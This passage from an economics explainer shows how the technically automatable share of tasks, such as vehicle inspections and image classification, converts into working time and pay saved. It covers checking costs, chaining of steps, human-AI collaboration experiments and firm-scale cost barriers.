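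### Subtracting the checking and handover time

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse worker takes 60 minutes to inspect a delivery, spending 40 looking for damage and 20 moving boxes and filling in forms. A camera then takes over all the looking. The worker now needs 10 minutes to check its results and 5 minutes to hand the work over, by placing the boxes in front of the camera and copying its results into the forms.

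| | By hand | Simple addition | With checking and handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for damage | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving boxes and filling in forms | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Checking the camera's results | – | – | 10 |
| Handing over | – | – | 5 |
| **Total minutes** | **60** | **20** | **35** |
| **Saved** | | **40 (67%)** | **25 (42%)** |

A nominal share of 67% therefore becomes a saving of 42%. If T is the length of the task, c the checking time and h the handover time, the share of time saved is

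δr − (c + h) ÷ T

The extra 15 minutes are a quarter of the hour, so the camera would slow the worker down in any 60-minute task where δr is below 25%. With a substitution ratio of 0.5, even this delivery would be only five minutes shorter.

The result also depends on which steps take longer when there is more work. If a delivery twice as large needs twice as much checking but the same five minutes of handover, the saving rises to 55 of 120 minutes, or 46%. If the worker checks only one in five deliveries of the original size, checking falls to an average of two minutes per delivery and the saving rises to 55%.

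It is best to keep δ at 67% and report c and h separately, because the camera can still technically do all the looking, and a better connection between the camera and the forms might remove most of the handover next year.

Real handovers can be expensive. In *How It's Made* (2021), Combemale, Ales and colleagues measured production steps in factories that make semiconductor parts for optical communications. In many steps, loading and unloading the machine accounted for more than 10% of the cost. They treat this as a lower limit on the cost of splitting up work, because passing on a half-finished product also takes time for both sides and leads to errors.

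Where the split falls also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes some points in a process as "natural seams", where the work has reached a result that is easy to explain and pass on, such as a finished design. At other points, the next person has to reconstruct what the previous one was doing. The paper uses this to explain why professors wipe their own blackboards. A cleaner would be cheaper per minute, but the professor would have to find one mid-lecture and explain what to wipe.

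### When the rest of the work changes speed

The non-automatable part may take less time once the other part is automated, even if the worker does the same things. Gong and Png tested this in four outlets of a Singapore supermarket group. At some checkouts, cashiers scanned the shopping and collected payment. At others, they only scanned and packed, and the customer paid at a machine. The same cashiers rotated between both, so the researchers could compare each cashier's scanning speed with and without the payment task.

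Cashiers scanned more than 10% faster when they didn't have to collect payment, and the slower cashiers gained more. Gong and Png think this is because effort on one task makes the other more tiring. At the ordinary checkouts, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment. The researchers couldn't completely rule out that customers behave differently at the two kinds of checkout, but they found no strong evidence that this explained the result.

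Suppose a cashier spends 40 minutes of each hour scanning and 20 collecting payment, and AI takes over payment. Simple addition gives a saving of 20 minutes, or 33%. This understates the saving if scanning also becomes 10% faster, because scanning then takes about 36.4 minutes and the total saving is 39%.

Automating one task can also raise the cost of the others. In the theoretical model of *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), workers know which tasks they prefer and the firm doesn't, and the cost can rise when this gap in knowledge matters a lot.

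### When the quality of each part affects the others

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) multiply the qualities of the tasks instead of simply adding the tasks up, so one bad result ruins the rest. They build on a model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

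In an invented example, a worker has 60 minutes for two tasks, and the quality of each is the fraction of the hour spent on it. The value of the result is the product of the two qualities, so spending 30 minutes on each task gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over the first task at the same quality of 0.5, the worker can spend the full hour on the second. Its quality rises to 1, and the value doubles to 0.5. The automatable share is 50%, but the firm saves no working time.

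The first machine also makes a second one harder to justify. A machine with a quality of 0.5 would previously have matched the worker on the second task, but now it would halve the value of the result. An analyst who scores the tasks one at a time would miss this. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to adopt several machines together for automation to be profitable, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure scores that add up tasks will overstate how much labour machines displace.

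How far this applies depends on whether extra time improves the remaining work. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives examples of jobs where it probably does, such as a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents and more on strategy. A truck driver learns nothing new by pressing a tyre for twice as long, so the driver would leave earlier and the time would be saved. The supermarket experiment fits the idea that workers do better with fewer tasks, but it measured speed and didn't test whether qualities multiply.

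### Automating neighbouring steps together

Demirer and colleagues start from the cost of checking. In their model, work is a fixed sequence of steps. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last result. When the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected human time for a chain is therefore

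time for one check of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × …)

where each q is the chance that the AI gets that step right. A longer chain fails more often but needs fewer checks.

Their main example has three steps. The times have no units in the model, but they are easier to follow as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One check | Chance AI succeeds | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
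| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the work takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes, compared with 39 by hand. But if AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the last one, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes, so the firm gives AI the second step too, even though AI fails at it seven times out of ten.

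An analyst who scored each step separately might count only the third as automatable, which is 8 of the 39 minutes, or 21%. Yet the chain saves 60% of the time. The automatable share is supposed to be an upper limit on the saving, but here the saving exceeds it because the analyst judged the steps in isolation.

The example generously assumes that one four-minute check of the final result will reveal a mistake in any of the three steps. That is doubtful in another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, in which AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a data scientist checks only the report. A well-written report can be based on the wrong data. Still, the check in the three-step example could take up to about nine minutes before the chain lost its advantage. Repeated attempts also suit a language model better than an image classifier, which normally gives the same answer to the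 same photograph.

The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps take 8 minutes each by hand and AI succeeds at them 70% of the time, while two others take 6 minutes each and AI succeeds 30% of the time. If the two kinds of step alternate, AI saves no time, and people do all 28 minutes of work. If the two 8-minute steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Any method that scores steps one by one gives both tasks the same automatable share, because their steps are identical.

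Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in real work. They combined existing exposure labels with data on which O*NET tasks people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They also used 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in order.

Steps done with AI came in longer runs than random shuffling would produce, though the runs averaged only 1.45 steps in the O*NET data and 1.16 in the business processes. This alone is weak evidence for chaining, because neighbouring tasks tend to be similar and AI may suit both for the same reason. A better test compared similar tasks in different occupations. With controls for the type of occupation or activity, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did. That difference is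 sizeable because only 13% of O*NET tasks involve AI.

The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. In the business processes, AI did a smaller share of the work when the exposed steps were spread out, even after accounting for how many there were. In the O*NET data, the researchers found no clear effect, perhaps because a language model had guessed the order of the steps. They describe all these results as associations. The data also can't show whether anyone checked only the last step of a run, which is the central idea of the researchers' model.

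Lund and colleagues cite this work as a reason for exposure scores to include information from job postings and workflow studies about how tasks depend on one another. For a single task, an analyst can start by listing the steps in order and marking where a person would have to check the result.

### Who can do the part that remains?

Automating part of a task can raise or lower wages, even when the automatable share and the minutes saved are the same. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the direction depends on whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. They assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, so wages fall while employment rises. Automating the easy tasks leaves work that fewer people qualify for, so wages rise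 while employment falls.

Their main examples are two occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers. The wages are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers mostly took over | Inexpert, such as basic bookkeeping | Expert, such as computing prices |
| Wage, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |
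| Workers, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and estimated the expertise each task needs from how rare and specialised the words in its description are. They acknowledge that accounting jobs could also have fallen because firms needed fewer clerks once each one got more done.

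Li and colleagues hold the wage fixed in their cost equation, so it leaves out this effect. Suppose a worker on $30 an hour does a 60-minute task, and a system takes over 40 minutes of expert work. The remaining 20 minutes cost $10 at the old wage, a saving of 67%. If someone on $18 an hour can do them, they cost $6, and the saving is 80%. But if the system takes over 40 minutes of easy work, the firm still needs the $30 worker and may eventually have to pay more per hour.

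The bundling assumption is reasonable when a handover would be difficult. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel expenses, which are hard to delegate fully because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. The assumption is less reasonable over a longer period, since firms can change which tasks each job includes. Demirer and colleagues allow for this in the second half of their model, and find that better AI could make jobs broader, because it reduces the skill a broad job requires, or narrower, because it can make handovers easier, for example by summarising what the last person did.

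### Redesigning the work so that the rest disappears

A simple split overestimates how much working time AI can save because it leaves out the time spent on checking and handover. A split based on how people work today can also underestimate the saving, because the firm may be able to change the work so that nobody has to do the remaining part. For example, pressure sensors in the wheels can remove the need to press the tyres.

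Inspecting rubber seals is a similar case. According to *Fully-Automatic Surface Inspection of O-Ring Seals* (2015), people still did most of this work at the time, partly because the small, cheap parts are hard to handle and the whole sealing surface is hard to see. An analyst who timed these inspectors would probably have put picking up and turning the seals in the non-automatable share. The paper describes a fully automatic system that measures the surface with a sheet of laser light, so nobody has to turn each seal by hand.

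Firms can also eliminate a task by redesigning the product. Combemale and colleagues studied semiconductor firms that merged several parts into one. If one part replaces two, nobody has to join them or inspect the join, so the automatable share of that inspection no longer matters.

Some work that seems to disappear has only moved to someone else. With the supermarket's payment machines, customers feed in the money themselves, a task cashiers used to do. This is a saving for the supermarket, but an analyst who wants to know how much human time a technology replaces should account for the time customers spend.

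Redesign can also take decades. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators once made up more than half of the workforce. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s and needed decades to finish. Connecting calls was tied to nearly every other activity in the business, so the company couldn't just replace operators with machines.

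An analyst can deal with this by publishing one estimate for the work as it is and another for a specific redesign. For the truck driver's 25-minute task, the camera's share was 36% to 48%. If the van also had sensors for tyre pressure, oil and washer fluid, the driver would save the three minutes spent reading fluid levels and perhaps one minute of pressing tyres. Opening the bonnet and pulling out the dipstick takes two minutes, but the driver would save only about one of them, because the bonnet still has to be opened every second time to top up the fluids. Including the nine minutes of looking, the camera and sensors could take over 14 of the 25 minutes, or 56%, before subtracting any time for checking.

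## Converting the automatable share into working time saved

Suppose a camera could technically take over 80% of the truck driver's inspection. If it judges the tyres, lights and fluids less reliably than the driver does, it saves less than 80% of the inspection time. Li and colleagues account for this with the substitution ratio r, which they calculate from two measures in information theory, entropy and cross-entropy loss.

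### Measuring the uncertainty in a decision

Entropy measures how uncertain a decision is before anyone has looked. If p is the probability of each possible answer and ln is the natural logarithm, then

H_task = −Σ p × ln p

For a tyre that is equally likely to be worn or sound, this gives 0.693. For an animal that is equally likely to belong to any of 500 species, it gives 6.21, about nine times as much, because nine yes-or-no questions that each halve the options are enough to pick one species out of 500.

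Cross-entropy loss measures how much uncertainty remains after an AI system has answered. An image classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss on one picture is −ln of the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. The average over many pictures is H_AI. A classifier that answers "50-50" for every tyre has a loss of 0.693, the same as the entropy, because its answers add no information.

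Workers make mistakes, so a replacement doesn't have to remove all the uncertainty. H_req is the loss that corresponds to a competent worker's accuracy. Li and colleagues take this accuracy from the error rates in their survey and convert it into a loss with a formula fitted to image classifiers. This conversion assumes that a worker and a classifier with the same accuracy leave the same uncertainty.

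### From uncertainty to the substitution ratio

Without AI, the worker has to reduce the uncertainty from H_task to H_req. With AI, the worker starts from H_AI instead. If working time is proportional to the uncertainty that the worker removes, then

time without AI = k × (H_task − H_req)

time with AI = k × (H_AI − H_req)

where k is the time per unit of uncertainty. The substitution ratio is the fraction of time saved, so k cancels out:

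r = 1 − (H_AI − H_req) ÷ (H_task − H_req) = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_req)

The ratio can't exceed 1, because even a system more accurate than the worker can't save more than all of the worker's time.

Take a decision with two equally likely answers, so that H_task = 0.693, and assume for illustration that H_AI = 0.20 and H_req = 0.10. Then

r = (0.693 − 0.20) ÷ (0.693 − 0.10) = 0.83

With δ = 0.8, the task's time falls by δ × r, or about 66%, not counting time for checking and handover. In the 30-minute inspection, the driver spends 4 minutes looking instead of 24.

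Li and colleagues' fitted formula gives an accuracy of about 97% for a loss of 0.20 on a two-class decision, and more than 99% for a loss of 0.10. So a driver may still have to do a sixth of the looking even when the camera is right 97% of the time.

The result also depends on how common each answer is. If only 5% of tyres are worn, H_task is about 0.20 instead of 0.693. A system with a loss of 0.20 does no better than giving every tyre a 5% chance of being worn, so r is zero. A system with a loss of 0.15 has an r of about 0.5, but assuming equally likely answers would give 0.92. Many inspections look for rare faults, so an analyst who assumes equal probabilities can greatly overestimate the saving.

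### Required accuracy when a task has many checks

A vehicle inspection consists of up to 20 separate checks, and a mistake on any of them makes the inspection wrong. If drivers get 5% of inspections wrong, a replacement has to be much more accurate than 95% on each check. Li and colleagues divide the allowed error by the number of subtasks, m:

allowed error per subtask = allowed error for the task ÷ m

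For a task with 20 checks, a 5% error rate on the whole task corresponds to an error rate of 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25% per check. A system with this per-check error rate gets all 20 checks right about 95% of the time (0.9975²⁰). With a 5% error rate per check, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

The table applies the fitted formula to a classifier that is right 97% of the time on each two-class check, for an inspection with an allowed error of 5%.

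| Number of checks | Allowed error on each | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 6 | 0.83% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.84 |

The same classifier counts as fully automating the looking step if the analyst treats that step as one decision, but not if the analyst splits it into 6 or 20 decisions. Whether the analyst chooses 6 or 20 matters much less than whether they split the step at all.

Dividing the error equally assumes that mistakes are independent. They may cluster, since bad light can hide a worn tyre and a cracked lamp on the same van. If all the mistakes fell on the same 5% of vans, an error rate of 5% on each check would be good enough. The survey also asked how often workers make mistakes on "this task", which some respondents may have taken to mean a single check. Dividing their answers by 20 would make the requirement far too strict.

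### Decisions with more possible answers

To find out how accuracy depends on the resources behind a system, Li and colleagues ran an experiment with a Swin Transformer, a type of image classifier. They first trained it on 500 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on tasks made from 500 other categories. They varied three things:

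- the number of classes, from 2 to 500, in four steps
- the number of training images per class, from 13 to 1,300, in five steps
- the size of the model, from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters, in four steps

This makes 80 configurations, with 50 observations of each. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts the loss from the number of classes, the amount of data, the number of training steps and the model's size. The curve explained 96% of the variation in the fifth of the data that they had held back for testing. They then used it to calculate r for two sets of resources:

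| | Small scale | Medium scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 5 million |
| **r with 2 classes** | **0.80** | **0.91** |
| **r with 500 classes** | **0.35** | **0.75** |

A small system can do most of a simple decision but only about a third of a complex one. In the 500-class case, an r of 0.35 is equivalent to narrowing 500 equally likely species down to about 56, and an r of 0.75 to narrowing them to about five. Extra resources also help less as the system grows. Increasing the data, training steps and model size by 1% each raises the 500-class ratio by 0.85% at small scale but by only 0.16% at medium scale.

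The four ratios come from a fitted curve, not from timing workers. The two-class figures are also lower than they would be for most real tasks. The published parameters reproduce them only if H_req is close to zero, meaning the replacement has to be almost perfect. With an H_req of 0.10, the small system's ratio would rise from 0.80 to about 0.94, and the medium system would fully automate the decision.

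Other features of the experiment could make the ratios too high. With two classes, the largest training set had 2,600 images, so even the small-scale figure extends the curve to almost ten times as much data. This probably matters little, because the amount of data has only a small effect on the curve for two-class tasks. It matters more that two random ImageNet categories, such as a goldfish and a lorry, are usually easy to tell apart. A worn tyre and a sound one look much more alike, but both tasks have two classes.

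### Is working time proportional to uncertainty?

Li and colleagues base this assumption mainly on the Hick-Hyman law. In the early 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman studied how quickly people respond to one of several possible signals, for example by pressing the button that matches a light. They found that reaction time rose linearly with the signals' entropy. Li and colleagues also cite later studies in which people read less predictable words more slowly and took longer over uncertain choices between two options.

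These findings support the idea that uncertainty takes time to resolve, but even if time rises in a straight line with uncertainty, a task with no uncertainty may still take some time. Suppose a driver needs 10 seconds to check a tyre, including 4 to crouch down and find the tread. If AI removes 83% of the uncertainty, it saves 83% of the other 6 seconds, or about 5 seconds. The true r is then 0.50, and the saving on a task with δ = 0.8 is 40% instead of 66%.

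The problem is clearer when faults are rare. With an H_req of 0.10, the formula implies that checking tyres takes a sixth as long when 5% are worn as when half are. But the driver has to crouch down either way, and may look just as carefully.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this more directly in an online experiment in July 2024, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and paid a bonus for every correct answer. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

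When the AI was certain, people took about 40% less time than when its estimate was 50%. If time were proportional to the remaining uncertainty, they would have needed no time at all. The formula leaves out the time they presumably spent reading the statement, entering an answer, and checking an estimate they didn't fully trust.

### Can a worker carry on where the AI stops?

The formula also treats AI and human effort as perfect substitutes, meaning that the AI removes some of the uncertainty and the worker removes the rest as efficiently as before. Li and colleagues call this a benchmark and say they chose it because the output of a single task is hard to measure. They illustrate it with radiology, where AI might narrow a long list of possible findings to a few and leave the final choice to a radiologist.

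In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how radiologists use AI help. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI system was trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

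The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's prediction was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Someone who correctly combined two independent sources would give each a weight of 1, but the radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87. The online fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6, so their main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in an experiment, that people underweight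 AI recommendations.

Whether the person and the AI rely on the same evidence also matters for r. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that whether AI helps or harms a person's decisions depends partly on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. If a photograph is too blurred for the classifier to judge the oil level, a driver who looks at the same photograph probably can't judge it either, but a driver who pulls out the dipstick can. The formula gives both drivers the same r because it includes how much uncertainty remains but not what information is needed to remove it.

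Results from a hospital system are more encouraging, though they provide little evidence about time per decision. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as the hospitals introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year, so people may learn to use such advice. The number of scans rose by 16%, while diagnostic speed stayed about the same and deaths did not change. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, which suggests a real gain in output. But if the tool had removed most of the work of reading a scan, diagnostic speed would probably have clearly increased too.

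### Dividing the cases instead of sharing each one

An average loss doesn't show how the uncertainty is spread across cases. One camera might give the right answer a probability of 100% on 71% of tyres and 50% on the rest. Another might give it a probability of 82% on every tyre. Both have an average loss of about 0.20, so the formula gives them the same r, but the driver can skip most of the tyres with the first camera and has to look at all of them with the second.

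In September 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested several ways of dividing the fact-checking work. About 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five arrangements. This table shows four of them and the result for AI alone. The times are averages over all statements, counting zero time for those the AI decided.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
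| People alone | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People see the AI's estimate every time | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| AI decides when confident, people see its estimate for the rest | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI decides when confident, people do the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |

Showing people the AI's estimate saved only 8% of their time. Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about saved 67% and gave more accurate results. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining statements added little, since the difference in accuracy between 74.9% and 74.7% could easily be due to chance.

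The formula gives an r of 1 because the AI alone was more accurate than people alone. That is right if an employer only wants to match people's accuracy and lets the AI decide everything. If the employer instead gives workers the same AI as an assistant, r is 0.08. So the substitution ratio depends on how the employer organises the work as well as on the AI's accuracy.

The best division also changes as AI improves. The researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people respond to a given estimate as they did in 2024. With web access, the model alone is right 86.4% of the time. The most accurate arrangement still gives people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Showing people the model's estimate and letting them decide every statement would reduce accuracy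 to 83.0%.

Evidence from radiology is broadly similar. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign X-ray diagnoses, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time, and found that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI. Assistance would make sense for more cases if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, so training could change this result.

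### Estimating the ratio from cases

For a system that decides some cases alone, an analyst can estimate r without assuming that time is proportional to uncertainty:

r = p + (1 − p) × s

Here p is the share of the automatable part's time that people now spend on cases the system could decide alone, and s is the fraction of time it saves them on the remaining cases. If a camera can decide checks that take 70% of the time spent looking, and its pictures save the driver 10% of the time on the rest, r is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73. With δ = 0.8, the time saved on the whole task is 0.8 × 0.73, or about 58%.

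To estimate p, the analyst can run the classifier on photographs of real vans and find the confidence level above which it makes few enough mistakes. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is at most 0.25%, the analyst needs about 1,200 answers above that level with no mistakes. The analyst can estimate s by timing drivers with and without the pictures.

The analyst also has to decide whether to count each check or each van as a case. If the camera gives a confident result on 95% of individual checks, and the uncertain results are spread at random, all 20 checks will be confident on only 36% of vans. The driver would still have to walk out to the other 64%, even if only one tyre needed a second look.

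## Adding task shares up to occupations and the economy

With δ = 0.8 and a substitution ratio of 0.73, a camera saves 58% of the truck driver's inspection time. To work out what that means for the whole job, an analyst needs to know how much of the job is inspection. For the economy, the analyst also needs each occupation's share of total pay:

share of a job saved = Σ (v × δ × r)

share of all pay saved = Σ (pay of the occupation × share of the job saved) ÷ total pay

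Here v is a task's weight within the job. If inspection has a weight of 5%, the camera saves 2.9% of the driver's job. If 1% of workers are such drivers and earn average pay, this adds about 0.03% to the economy's total.

### Importance as a stand-in for time

O*NET doesn't record how many hours workers spend on each task, but it does have ratings of how important each task is to the job. Both vision studies turn these ratings into weights:

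v = (importance of the task ÷ number of its activities) ÷ sum of the importance of all tasks in the job

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary baking assistant with only two tasks, kneading dough (importance 5) and mixing dough (importance 3). Kneading accounts for 5/8 of the assistant's pay and mixing for 3/8. If mixing has two activities, each accounts for 3/16.

The ratings run only from 1 to 5, so they can't reflect large differences in time. Suppose the truck driver's job has 20 tasks, with driving rated 5 and the other 19 rated 4. Driving then has a weight of 5/81, or 6%, even if the driver spends half the week at the wheel. Since the weights add up to 100%, the other 44 percentage points go to the remaining tasks. An inspection that takes one hour a week would count as two hours.

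Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say whether time, skill or effort determines what a worker earns for a given task. Time seems the right measure for estimating savings, though, because a firm normally pays the same hourly wage whatever the worker is doing. An hour saved on easy work is therefore worth as much to the firm as an hour saved on hard work, at least while wages stay fixed.

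Li and colleagues call their weights shares of working time, but they too calculate them from importance ratings, even though their survey asked people what percentage of their time each task takes. Their method therefore uses importance twice, because GPT-4o also used importance scores to estimate δ. Comparing the weights with the survey answers would show how much the choice of importance over reported time matters.

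### When a bakery has too little at stake

The weights also affect investment decisions. For the small bakery with five bakers, checking ingredients has a weight of 6%, so automating it could save about $14,000 a year in wages.

Svanberg and colleagues add 45% to wages for the other costs of employing someone, which brings the saving to about $21,000 a year. That saving is worth about $95,000 over the five years they expect a system to last, with future savings discounted at 5% a year. They estimate that a custom system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, which comes to about $2.9 million over five years at the same discount rate, not including data and computing.

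A system's "minimum viable scale" is the scale at which it costs the same as the labour it replaces. With these numbers, a bakery would need about 150 bakers to cover the engineering costs alone, assuming a camera can take over the whole check. If half of the check is smelling and touching the ingredients, δ is 0.5 and the bakery would need about 300 bakers.

The engineering costs are a weak point because they come from a single IBM project, which forecast demand and didn't involve images. It used six engineers at $40,000 a month each. Svanberg and colleagues also tested a "bare-bones" system that needs only two part-time engineers and gets its data and computing for free. It would cost about $720,000 over five years, which is low enough to pay off for an employer with about 38 bakers but still far too high for one with five.

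### From 36% of jobs to 0.4% of pay

Svanberg and colleagues applied this comparison to US businesses outside farming. They found that 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one that the firm would save money by automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay, and the ones worth automating account for 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay.

The 36% figure is much larger than the 1.6% figure because vision tasks make up only a small part of most jobs that include them. Dividing 1.6% by 36% gives an average of about 4% of the work in those jobs, assuming the jobs pay about the average wage.

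Changing one cost assumption at a time, such as cutting engineering costs by 80%, raised the share of vision-task pay that firms could profitably automate from 23% to 33% at most. With the bare-bones system, the share rose to 49%. Even with free data and computing, about half of the pay would stay with workers, because so many firms have only a few people doing each task. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

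### Sharing one system between firms

Instead of building its own system, a bakery could rent one that thousands of other bakeries also use. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if a single system did each vision task for the whole economy, the tasks worth automating would account for 88% of the pay for vision tasks.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with vision shares and with partial automation as an option. The percentages in this table refer to pay for the visual parts of tasks:

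| One system serves | Pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| One firm | 10.8% |
| One industry group | 96.7% |
| One subsector | 98.3% |
| One sector | 99.1% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% |

The 10.8% consists of 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. At the scale of the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8%. Partial automation almost disappears because firms that share a system can afford a more accurate one.

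Almost all of the increase comes with the step from one firm to one industry group. At firm scale, more than 99.99% of firms don't automate any vision task, and the 10.8% comes from a tiny number of very large employers.

However, these calculations leave out the cost of getting firms to share. Svanberg and colleagues note that providers have to find and persuade customers, and they cite a sales blog for a success rate as low as 20% in selling IT to large companies. Firms may also refuse to give a provider the images it needs for training. The researchers therefore doubt that any provider could win more than a fraction of its market. Some of them write in *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, a Brookings summary of the 2024 study, that the case for customised systems depends partly on whether providers can reach a larger scale.

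General models offer another way to avoid the cost of custom systems. Svanberg and colleagues expected these models to leave many tasks to specialised systems, partly because no outside company would have pictures of, say, every spare part a manufacturer makes. This argument is still good in the case of spare parts but weaker for spotting mouldy flour or a flat tyre, which look much the same everywhere.

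### What changed between the two studies

At firm scale, the share worth automating fell from 23% in the first study to 10.8% in the second. At the scale of the whole economy, it rose from 88% to 99.6%. The studies share a list of tasks and several researchers, but many of their assumptions differ:

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for each task | Full automation or none | Full, partial or none |
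| Pay that counts as visual | All pay for the task–activity pair | The vision share of that pay |
| Accuracy a system needs | The worst that a qualified worker could get away with | What workers typically achieve |
| Systems per task | One | One for each subtask |
| Engineering cost over five years | About $2.9 million | About $3.5 million |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Mix of jobs in a firm | About ten equally common occupations at a single site | The average mix for its industry |
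| Wage data | 2022 | 2024 |

Some of these changes, such as the stricter accuracy requirements and higher engineering costs, make automation less attractive. Partial automation gives firms another option, which should make them more willing to adopt AI. The researchers also replaced the formula that predicts how much data a system needs. Nobody has published a version that changes the assumptions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

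The totals for the whole economy are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues report that automation remains below 4% of all pay even if one system serves everyone. In the earlier study, entire vision tasks accounted for 1.6%. If the newer figure is close to 4%, it is more than twice as large, even though counting only the visual parts of tasks should have made it smaller.

The denominator might explain this. In their step-by-step account, Li and colleagues divide by the pay of the workers in their merged data, which is built around the vision tasks. If the data leaves out occupations without any vision tasks, the result is a share of pay only in occupations that have them. In the earlier study, that share would also have been about 4%. But the main text describes the denominator as pay for all activities, so this is only a guess.

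### Security screeners and zoologists

Two occupations show how differently the same method can treat visual work. These results assume that one system serves each industry group.

| | Airport security screeners | Zoologists |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of vision tasks in the job | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Share of the job automated | 24.1% | 5.9% |
| Of which full automation | 23.8% | 0% |

Vision systems take over almost all of the screeners' vision tasks but less than half of the zoologists'. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the tasks. Most of the screeners' tasks involve two or three decisions with at most 15 possible answers each, while both of the zoologists' tasks have more than 250 possible answers per decision.

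The number of decisions in a task also seems to matter. AI saves 72% of the task when zoologists identify and classify animals, which involves one decision with about 260 possible answers. It saves only 12% when they count or estimate plant and wildlife populations, which involves ten decisions with about 250 possible answers each. Ten decisions require ten separately trained systems, each allowed only a tenth of the task's total error.

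The screeners' 24% is a sum of importance weights, not a measured share of their working time. If a screener watches X-ray images for half of every shift, for example, these weights would be a poor guide to how that screener's time is divided.

### How an error in the vision share affects the totals

Li and colleagues report two rates. Both have the pay that AI saves on top, which is proportional to δ:

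rate among automatable work = Σ (δ × r × pay for the task) ÷ Σ (δ × pay for the task)

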